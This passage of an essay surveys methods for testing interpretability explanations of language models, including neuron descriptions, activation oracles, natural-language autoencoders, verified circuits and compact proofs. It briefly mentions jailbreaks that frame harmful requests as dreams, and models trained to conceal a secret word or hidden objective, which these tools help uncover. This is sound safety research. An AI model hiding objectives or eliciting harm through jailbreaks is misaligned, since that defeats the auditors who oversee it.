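The program skips any quote mark that doesn't follow a bracket, and it counts `('` as an opener even inside a double-quoted string. Both summaries are right when a prompt contains only one string, which opens right after a bracket and has no further `("` or `('` inside it, so a test on such prompts can't distinguish them.

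Before a solver could check the loose summary, someone would have to write it as a second program that tracks which strings are open. The solver could then find inputs like those in the last three rows. But its result would apply to the second program, and a person would still have to judge whether that program is a fair reading of the summary.

### Simulating activations from a description

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a description, they had GPT-4 use it to guess how active the neuron would be on various pieces of text. The score was the correlation between these guesses and the real activations.

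A score based on ten pieces of text, five on which the neuron is most active and five random ones, tends to miss descriptions that are too general. Huang, Geiger and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if a random piece contains "2001". If one piece in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five will is about 0.5 percent. Otherwise the description can get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to "2001".

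They therefore tested for two kinds of error separately. They defined the meaning of each description as a set of strings, then looked for strings in the set that didn't activate the neuron and strings outside it that did. For example, the claim that the quote program returns a double quote if and only if a double quote opened the string wrongly includes `x = "hi` and wrongly excludes `print("a", 'b`.

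Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied the test to 300 of the best descriptions, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, the neuron responded to only 64 percent of the test strings that fitted its description, and the description covered only half of the strings that activated the neuron. A neuron described as "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence but responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not do better on the test (the correlation was −0.1), although scores this high have little room to vary.

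A language model classified strings by whether they fitted a description, and it made most of its mistakes on descriptions about spelling. For these, the researchers used a small pattern-matching program instead of the model, in effect replacing the description with code.

### Intervening on what a description names

A neuron can respond to years without the model using it to work with years. To test for this, Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran interchange interventions on prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replacing the neuron's value with its value from a prompt about a different year. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role given in their descriptions. This may be partly because a model can spread a concept over many neurons, which would make a single neuron the wrong unit to explain.

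This kind of test needs a description that identifies a part of the model. "The model remembers the opening quote" doesn't identify one, so someone must first choose which attention head to test. The result then depends on that choice as well as on the description.

### Asking readers to predict behaviour

The most direct test is to give people a description and ask them to predict what the model will do on new inputs. Someone who relied on the loose summary would get three of the four rows in the table wrong. If readers predicted 300 fresh prompts without a mistake, then by the 3/n rule their error rate on prompts of the same kind would be below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound wouldn't depend on any of the steps between the weights and the description. But it would hold only for similar readers, and some of them might have guessed the answers without the description.

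In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt proposes using prediction for training as well as testing. Steinhardt argues for training AI assistants on tasks that require knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions, and then making what they learn available to people. More data and computing power should make such assistants better, whereas a person tracing circuits by hand can't speed up in the same way. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding an assistant when its answers help people make correct predictions, with another language model standing in for the people.

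### Predictive Concept Decoders

Steinhardt's example is a system from the research organisation Transluce, described in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). An encoder reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reduces them, at each token, to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, an adapted copy of the same language model, receives only these concepts. In the main training stage, the encoder reads activations from 16 tokens of web text and the decoder has to predict the next 16. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions.

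The encoder produces concepts without access to the question, so it can't tailor them to a particular answer. The decoder receives these concepts but not the activations, so all its information about the activations comes through concepts that people can inspect.

The researchers tested the system on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. When a jailbreak presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action in 50 percent of cases, while every other method stayed below 30 percent. For another jailbreak, removing the concept bottleneck, the part of the system that people can inspect, more than tripled the decoder's success rate. The bottleneck had left out information the decoder needed.

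The concepts can support or cast doubt on a surprising answer. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers cited legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning "legal or formal contexts". Huang, Choi and colleagues count this as independent support. However, the description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts too. These descriptions come from an automated method that scores them by simulation, which is poor at catching descriptions that are too general.

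The decoder's explanation of an arithmetic mistake has better support. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and about 30 percent of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. That intervention shows that dates contribute to the mistake, which a matching label alone would not show.

### Activation oracles

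Other systems have no list of concepts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model, the oracle, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the oracle named a secret word, "tree", that the other model had learned to hint at without ever saying.

An oracle can also give a right answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) discusses text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the prompt from the activations and bases its answer on that text. Anyone who had read the prompt could give the same answer, so the answer reveals nothing more about the model's internal reasoning.

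Oracles also invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that recur. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. Bauer and colleagues raised this to 94.3 percent by requiring at least 8 of 10 answers to agree, but only 19.4 percent of the items met that requirement. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, because an oracle can repeat the same mistake.

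### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together at Anthropic. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

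FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude and later penalised large departures from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the information seems to lie mostly in their ordinary meaning rather than in a hidden code. But the descriptions made false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to identify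 which claims were true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction only tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A text could do this without describing the activation, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on a small Qwen model that suggests this can happen. Training began with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The finished system explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for one trained normally, but a language model judged only 0.7 percent of its claims about the prompt to be true, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal system. Reconstruction may have remained good because even the false summaries usually quoted the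 end of the text correctly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also test descriptions by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested a plan to use "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model completed the new rhyme, usually with "mouse" or "house". This shows that the edited content can affect the output, which a reconstruction score alone doesn't show. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits reveal a causal connection, but point out that the same effect would occur whether the activation held a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

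Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether better reconstruction makes descriptions more useful. Results on all their evaluations improved sharply in the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. They also tried rewarding claims that a language model could verify. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague and full of hedges, probably because a vague claim is less likely to be false.

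The descriptions can still contain information that is hard to get otherwise. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about an essay writer's native language, it usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the essay itself.

### Do the descriptions help anyone predict?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests descriptions by whether they help predict the effect of editing a prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function with parameters called `max` and `min`, stating the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made this error in only 1 of 30. A correct explanation of the error should help a reader predict this change.

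They collected over a thousand such edits for each of two models and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which ones would make a large difference. Sometimes it saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into labelled features. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors.

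The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly attributed the behaviour to that part of the prompt in only 0.6 percent of cases. A reader who learns that a model represents parameter names and number ranges still doesn't know that the names caused the mistake.

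The test has limits. The predictor couldn't intervene on the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. Some effects may also be unpredictable from any description. The same kinds of tools have helped in other tests, especially on models that researchers had trained to hide something. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions helped an AI agent discover a model's hidden objective without access to the model's training data.

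Descriptions can also suggest where to look for the cause of a behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. However, when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues described only the behaviour to other models, Opus 4.5 named the same cause among its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.1 did so in all 10.

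### Two ends or a chain

Trained explainers are an alternative to a chain of checked steps. They are scored only by comparing the network's activations or behaviour with what someone can reconstruct or predict from the text. Researchers can therefore test the words people read, on models far too large for a solver. But they can't tell from a good score why the text works. The explainer may have recovered the prompt, the reader may have relied on general knowledge, or a few accurate words may have made up for many false ones. If a prediction fails, there are usually no intermediate steps to examine. Predictive Concept Decoders are a partial exception, because people can inspect the concepts.

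People can examine each artifact in a chain separately, and solvers can prove some of the links. So far this works only for small circuits on bounded domains, and the proofs stop at the program, so the summary needs its own test. Even if every earlier link were proved, a reader relying on a loose summary would still expect the wrong quote mark after `x = "hi`.

Most of the trained explainers also describe something other than what the program aims to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their descriptions cover what an activation contains at one point, not the algorithm the model runs. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* (2026) proposes a variant that would describe what changes between an earlier layer and a later one.

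### The program as the official explanation

One way to keep the guarantee is to make the program the official explanation and treat the prose as commentary, much as a law is binding and its explanatory notes are not. The guarantee then applies to the program on its declared domain. A careless summary can still mislead readers, but it can't invalidate the proof, and anyone who doubts the summary can run the program.

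The program also makes the commentary easier to test. Several people or language models could each turn the summary into code without seeing the official program, and a solver could compare their versions with it. The summary is probably ambiguous if the versions disagree with one another, and probably wrong if they agree with one another but not with the official program. For the loose summary, a counterexample such as `x = "hi` would show the writer which condition to add.

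This arrangement depends on people being able to read the program. When Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translated a four-layer transformer exactly, the resulting program had more than 16 million lines. People could run a program that long, but they would learn how it works only from the commentary, so the commentary would be the official explanation in practice. To preserve some of the guarantee, its writers could include only statements that have been formally stated and proved about the program, such as "if the last opener is a double quote after a bracket, the program never returns a single quote". Readers would then know some facts about the program, though perhaps not how it works.

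Steinhardt suggests something similar for trained explainers: the encoder could pass on propositional formulas instead of a list of concepts. These formulas join simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", and a solver could compute what follows from them. But the simple statements would still be learned concepts with English labels, and each label would need the same tests as any other description.

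## What if the model is changed so that its circuit can be verified?

If a program explains a circuit, one can install the program in the model, so that the explanation becomes part of the computation. Somani did this with a quote-closing circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, and then proved four properties of the circuit on 1,280 prompts. The proofs apply to the altered model. Somani altered the model only after searches of the original had failed to produce small circuits that were always right.

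### The search for an exact circuit

Somani looked for circuits for the quote task and for the related choice between a square and a curly closing bracket. A search selected each circuit using a set of development prompts, and Somani then tested the circuit once on fresh prompts. After a failure, Somani added those fresh prompts to the development set and tested the next round's new circuits on new prompts.

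| Round | Development prompts | Fresh prompts | Errors, quote circuit | Errors, bracket circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 1 | 0 |

The circuits that failed had been right on every development prompt. For round C, Somani prioritized making a circuit's smallest margin as large as possible over keeping the circuit small. The bracket circuit then made no mistakes, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so the search had not narrowed down which heads matter. The quote circuit had only 17 edges and failed once.

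Both tasks call for the same algorithm: find the opening symbol and copy its type. Somani therefore attributes the difference to how the model spreads each behaviour over its parts, not to task difficulty.

An earlier pilot seemed to find exact circuits for both tasks. Its 128 prompts turned out to be 16 templates repeated eight times, and Somani no longer counts it as evidence.

Even an exact circuit would have been hard to verify, because the products inside attention are too complex for a solver in a model with 768 channels.

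### Removing what solvers can't handle

Somani's model already differed from GPT-2 in two ways. Its attention heads used sparsemax, a variant of softmax that gives many positions exactly zero weight. Its neurons used LeakyReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant. Both functions consist of straight-line pieces.

Layer normalisation was a further obstacle. Before each layer, it rescales the residual stream:

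(x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of the channels and σ is their standard deviation. Because σ depends on every channel, a solver has to handle square roots and division by a variable. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) had shown in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that GPT-2 models can work without computing σ. They replaced it with a fixed number in one normalisation layer at a time, training the model a little after each change. With σ fixed, the operation is linear and can be merged into the weights of the next layer. Somani removed all 25 normalisation layers this way over 5,000 training steps, and the model's loss rose by only 0.0087.

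Somani tested how much this helps on a tiny model with about 8,000 weights. The first version replaced layer normalisation with a function built from straight-line pieces. In one training run, the verifier could not determine whether the circuits were robust on 64 of the 128 inputs for each task, although no wrong choice turned up. In a model without normalisation, it proved robustness in every case. The number of logical conditions per edge of the quote circuit also fell from about 113,000 to 66,000.

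However, a small rise in average loss can hide large local changes. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2 XL, the median loss on a broad collection of texts rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, but a very small share of the texts drove the average from 2.4 to 130. They advise caution in using such models as stand-ins for the originals.

The last change was to the attention heads. Like Hayes and colleagues, Somani replaced only a head's attention pattern and kept its value and output weights, which determine what it copies. A short program produces the new pattern by selecting positions based on their tokens and their place in the text. For a given prompt, the pattern is fixed, and everything the head does afterwards is linear. Somani wrote programs for both heads in the quote circuit, 7.11 and 9.0 (the number before the point is the layer).

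### How retraining bypassed the programs

With the programs installed, the full model chose the wrong quote on 23 of 1,280 prompts. Retraining the whole model to fix these errors can teach it a bypass, a way to get the right answer without the programs. The programs would still be in the model and look like an explanation, even though the model no longer relied on them.

This happened even in the tiny model. Ordinary retraining restored the right answers but left the programs unnecessary. When Somani added a penalty to make each program matter, the computation moved to a later head. Somani obtained circuits that depended on their programs only after making the penalty stricter and adding a program for the new head.

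The same recipe failed at the scale of GPT-2. Two attempts of 10,000 steps each did not reach full agreement on the prompts. A corrected version did, but deleting both programs then changed none of the full model's choices.

To find where the bypass came from, Somani set the outputs of both heads to zero in the model as it was before any program was installed. The model still chose the right quote on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, or 98.1 percent. Most of the bypass therefore already existed, and retraining only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts. Removing the entire selected circuit left 710 right answers, not far above the 640 expected from guessing.

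### Training that can't create a new bypass

Somani's solution was to freeze every weight outside the two program heads and train only weights inside them. The argument is short. Let z be the combined output of the program heads, and let F be the rest of the model, with its weights frozen:

normal model: F(x, z)

model without the programs: F(x, 0)

The trainable weights affect the model only through z. When z is set to zero, they have no effect, so the model without the programs is the same function before and after training. If it failed on 24 prompts before training, it still fails on those 24.

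Suppose that on some prompt the frozen weights put the correct quote 0.5 behind the wrong one, and the program head adds 0.3 in favour of the correct quote, which then loses by 0.2. Doubling the head's output would put the correct quote ahead by 0.1. Unrestricted training could instead change the other weights to favour the correct quote by 0.5, and the head would no longer be needed. With those weights frozen, the correct quote still loses by 0.5 without the head.

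Somani recorded hashes of the frozen weights before and after training, so others can confirm that none of them changed. Training just two numbers, one scaling factor for each head, was enough for the model to choose correctly on all 1,280 prompts. Somani also tried training one factor per channel, and then the heads' full value and output weights. All three versions were right on every prompt, and still got 1,256 right without the programs. The final model uses the third version because it had the lowest perplexity.

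This procedure rules out a new bypass but leaves the old one in place. The final model depends on the programs for the right choice on only 24 prompts, or 1.9 percent, so the verified circuit is not its only way of closing quotes.

Somani had also planned to require that each program be necessary by itself. Head 9.0 failed this test because removing it changed no choices. Somani openly replaced the requirement with a weaker one, partly on the grounds that training should not create a dependence that the frozen model never had.

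### The four properties

A new search on all 1,280 prompts dropped head 9.0 and left a circuit with three edges:

embedding → first MLP layer → program head 7.11 → logits

Its broad structure resembles that of the quote circuit that Gao and colleagues found.

In the table, C is the circuit, D is the list of 1,280 prompts, and d gives the choice between the two closing quotes. P is a reference program that returns the expected quote. It is separate from the attention program inside the head.

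| Property | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | for every x in D: d(C, x) = P(x) | all 1,280 prompts |
| Edge necessity | for every edge e, some x in D: d(C, x) ≠ d(C without e, x) | 640 such prompts for each edge |
| Invariance | prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same choice | all 1,280 prompts |
| Robustness | the choice stays the same if every channel of the circuit's final stream shifts by up to 0.01 | all 1,280 prompts |

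Equivalence already implies invariance if P ignores the irrelevant content, because the circuit always matches P. Edge necessity is also easy to satisfy here, because the circuit is a single chain. Cutting any edge stops information about the quote from reaching the end, so the circuit presumably gives the same answer to every prompt. Half the prompts need a double quote and half a single one, which would explain the 640.

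Robustness is the only property that enumeration can't establish, because it covers infinitely many possible shifts. The rule that compares a margin with the sum of weight differences gives each prompt a radius, the largest shift below which the choice is certain to stay the same:

ρ(x) = min over t of [ margin over t / Σ|u_y − u_t| ]

As before, u_y and u_t are the output weights of the chosen token y and a rival t. Suppose a stream has three channels, with weights (1.0, −0.5, 0.2) for the double quote and (−0.5, 0.5, 0.2) for the single quote. The weights differ by 1.5, 1.0 and 0, which sum to 2.5. If the double quote leads by 0.05, the radius is 0.05/2.5, or 0.02. In the worst case, the first channel falls by 0.02 and the second rises by 0.02. These changes reduce the lead by 0.03 and 0.02, which brings it to zero.

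On the 1,280 prompts, the radius ranged from 0.0151 to 0.0364, with a median of 0.0226. These shifts are small, since the channels near the full model's output have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and 0.01 is roughly 3 percent of that. The rest of the model also writes to the final stream, and its contributions are probably far larger than the radius. The robustness proof therefore can't extend the result from the circuit to the full model.

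### What the proof cost and what it covers

Somani's first method translated the whole circuit into logical conditions, which took about 494 seconds for a single prompt. At that rate, the full list of prompts would have taken more than seven days. The final method uses the fact that each prompt determines every choice in advance. The program's selected positions are known, and exact arithmetic shows whether each neuron's input is positive or negative, so the circuit reduces to sums and products of fractions. Checking all four properties on all the prompts took 67 seconds, with no measurable time spent on solver search.

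The changes also made the model slightly worse at predicting text:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 design | 3.134 | 23.0 |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 | 24.5 |
| Without normalisation | 3.206 | 24.7 |
| With calibrated programs | 3.241 | 25.6 |

Perplexity rose by about 11 percent, and more than half of the increase in loss came from sparsemax. Sparsemax might be unnecessary, because the verifier never has to describe the frozen parts of the model. Somani suggests trying the method on models with ordinary softmax attention. Perplexity was the only measure of general ability, so the harm to other skills may have been larger or smaller.

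The proof shows only that, on each of 1,280 listed prompts, a three-edge circuit in the calibrated model ranks the expected closing quote above the other one, even if every channel of its final stream shifts by up to 0.01. It applies to a version of the circuit written in exact fractions, which differs slightly from the floating-point arithmetic computers normally use. Somani also ran the full calibrated model on the same prompts, and it chose correctly every time, but that result is a measurement rather than part of the proof.

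The proof covers only the two quote tokens and the prompts on the list. The list combines the development and fresh prompts from round C. Somani used all of them to choose the programs and train the heads, so no fresh prompts were left to estimate the failure rate on other prompts. A solver found a failure outside the list, on an artificial input from an earlier test set of sequences with at most three tokens.

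Somani hasn't yet built a bracket circuit in the same way. The result also doesn't show that the original model's attention heads followed the programs.

### Training models to have small circuits

Somani altered a trained model for one behaviour. Weight-sparse training instead constrains the whole model from the start, without targeting a particular behaviour. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. Each neuron ends up with few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a computation over many parts. For the same loss on Python code, circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model.

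The circuits were small enough to trace nearly every connection. The four main components of the quote circuit had only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit used 9 of them. Understanding a circuit still took a researcher about a day, but it led to testable predictions. For example, the bracket circuit averages its signal over all earlier tokens, so unmatched brackets in a comment should cause errors. When Gao and colleagues added such a comment, the model closed a flat list with two brackets instead of one.

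None of this proves that a circuit agrees with its model. Pruning can build a circuit that the model doesn't use, and *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* identifies layer normalisation as one reason. A pruned circuit writes less to the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what remains, so weak signals that hardly matter in the full model can determine the circuit's output. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well. Fixing the scaling did not always improve the circuits, and in one of Drori's models it made them generalise worse. Somani's model has no normalisation, so this rescaling can't occur there.

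Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested individual weights instead of pruned circuits. They counted a weight as interpretable if a short description of when it matters held up reliably on new text. About 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model were interpretable, and about 10 percent in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps a great deal by this measure, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no adequate description.

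The main obstacle is computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of similar ability, and they expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as ordinary ones. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still says it is difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

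Other designs restrict activations instead of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the model's next token at least 95 percent of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. But each circuit covers only one prompt, so its declared domain is even smaller than Somani's.

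*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller loss of efficiency for a coarser kind of interpretability. Its models pass information through a fixed library of concepts, mostly topics of the training text. The resulting loss was small and stayed constant over a thousandfold range of computing power. Knowing which topics a model draws on is far less than knowing its circuit, so the result doesn't show that models with small circuits would lose as little efficiency.

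### Starting from an existing model

People who already have a model may prefer to simplify it. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix as the product of two mostly zero matrices. This needs little or no data, and they applied it to single matrices in models of up to 27 billion weights. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors accumulated, and they had to retrain the remaining nonzero values. The circuits they find are those of the approximation rather than the original model.

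*Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges. It argues that small circuits are useful because people can test them exhaustively. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets of edges, while one with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰. The smaller circuits predicted the original model's failures better than circuits of the same size found without the extra training. However, the smaller circuits' next-token probabilities still differed from the original model's, with a median KL divergence of 0.215 (0 would mean identical probabilities).

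Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one without altering the ordinary model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate activations between the two models at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two models represent the quote type in related ways, but a change that transfers in one direction doesn't show that their circuits match.

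### Using the checked object in place of the original

The difference between the two models stops mattering if people run the one they have verified. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed this for controllers, which are programs that choose actions for a machine or a player in a game. They trained a neural network to do a task, then trained a decision tree to imitate it. In each round, they ran the current tree, recorded what the network would do in the situations the tree reached, and trained a new tree on all the data so far. They gave more weight to situations where a wrong action would hurt performance more.

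For a simplified version of the game Pong, the resulting tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues then used the solver Z3 to look for any starting position from which the tree could lose. Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. They added a node to handle this case, and Z3 proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

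The original network did not have this fault, though Bastani and colleagues point out that they couldn't tell whether it had others. The tree's fault was therefore not evidence of a fault in the network, and the proof about the repaired tree doesn't show whether the network can lose. Disagreement with the network would count against the tree as an explanation, but it is harmless if the tree replaces the network and plays the game well.

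The proof about the tree is also more useful than a proof that it imitates the network, because it concerns the outcome of the game. It covers continuous ranges of positions and speeds, assuming the ball never moves too slowly vertically. It requires an exact description of the game's physics, which Bastani and colleagues didn't have for the Atari version of Pong. For that version, they could prove only that small changes in the game's state wouldn't alter the tree's action. For a simulated running robot, the tree grew to 9,757 nodes and performed slightly worse than the network, and they report no proof about it.

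Somani's model lies between these cases. Only the attention pattern of a few heads comes from a program, and the frozen remainder still does almost everything else. A developer who deployed the calibrated model would have a proof about one choice on a short list of prompts, but somewhat worse predictions on all text. That is not worth it for closing quotes, where a short program could do the whole job. It might be worth it for a behaviour with serious consequences, if the declared domain covered the inputs that matter and the old bypass could be removed.

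Altering a model that is already in use can defeat the purpose of auditing it. Retraining may weaken or remove the behaviour the auditor is looking for, and the unaltered model that users talk to would still have it.

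## Can an explanation be used to prove something about the original model directly?

Researchers can use an explanation to shorten a proof about a model's original weights, though so far this has worked only for very small models. The method doesn't require a surrogate model or any changes to the weights. If the explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid but the result is weaker, such as "at least 60 percent accurate" instead of "at least 95 percent", whereas one faulty link in a chain of artifacts can make the conclusion false.

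In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use explanations of 151 small transformers to prove claims about the models' performance. A compact proof takes much less computation than running the model on every input.

### The largest of four numbers

Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. This is the Max-of-K task with K = 4, which has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The models have one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, they are right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

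The output of such a simple model splits into three paths:

logits = softmax(attention scores) × copied values + direct path

The first path sets how much the head attends to each number, and the second turns the attended numbers into logits. The direct path bypasses the head and carries the last number to the output.

Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. Given 20, 19, 19 and 19, the head therefore puts about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53 percent, of its attention on the 20. The order of the numbers and the direct path hardly matter.

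### A program and an argument

The proof consists of a program C, which computes a number from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy:

for every model M: C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

People have to make the argument only once, as with a verified compiler. Running C on a particular model then gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy, and the record of the run completes the proof. Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A program that always returns 0 would satisfy the condition with a very short proof but give only a trivial bound.

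An explanation never covers everything in the weights. Gross and colleagues handle the unexplained parts with worst-case ablation. They assume these parts take whatever values would hurt the model's accuracy most, rather than setting them to zero or to an average. Suppose the explained parts score the right answer 5 points above every other answer, and the unexplained parts can reduce this lead by at most 3. Then the model must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof counts the input as an error, even though the model may well get it right.

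### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It needs no explanation of how the model works and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

A second proof, called cubic, uses the split into paths. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20 and the other two are 7 and 31. Multiplying 50's lead over a rival by the softmax's total, which is always positive, gives a sum with one term for each position. If we ignore order, the terms for 7 and 31 add up to the average of what two 7s and two 31s would contribute. So if the model is right on 50, 7, 7, 20 and on 50, 31, 31, 20, it must also be right on 50, 7, 31, 20. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and it accounts for order by assuming the worst order. This takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations and proves an average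 accuracy of 95.3 percent.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the program can group them and use a worst-case value for what the head copies from them. For the direct path, it also uses the worst value over all possible last numbers instead of calculating the value for each one.

Such a bound is needlessly loose when it adds worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a score has two parts. For one token, the first part is 5 and the second is about 0. For another, the first is 0 and the second is about 5. In both cases the second part can vary by up to 0.1 either way. The score is never below 4.9, but adding the separate minimums gives −0.1. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving each token's average second part into the first part before taking minimums. The first part is then 5 for both tokens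 and the remainder is at least −0.1, so the bound is 4.9. The table calls this method "averaging".

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

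The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But it proves nothing about roughly 790,000 sequences, while the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The next step shortens the proof by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. That reduction in length isn't worth the lost accuracy on models this small, but the savings grow with size. Doubling the range of numbers multiplies the main part of the computation by 32 for brute force, by 8 for the cubic proof and by 4 for the sub-cubic ones.

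How well the explanation fits the model also affects the bound. The simplified attention scores depend on a single pattern, the size of the number attended to. In the average model, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. In models where this pattern was more dominant, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds. In AXRP's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross says the main lesson is a way to measure how much an explanation compresses a model.

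The bound also requires an exact definition of a correct answer. That is easy to give for a task like finding the largest of four numbers, but not for most of what people want from a language model.

### Errors without a pattern

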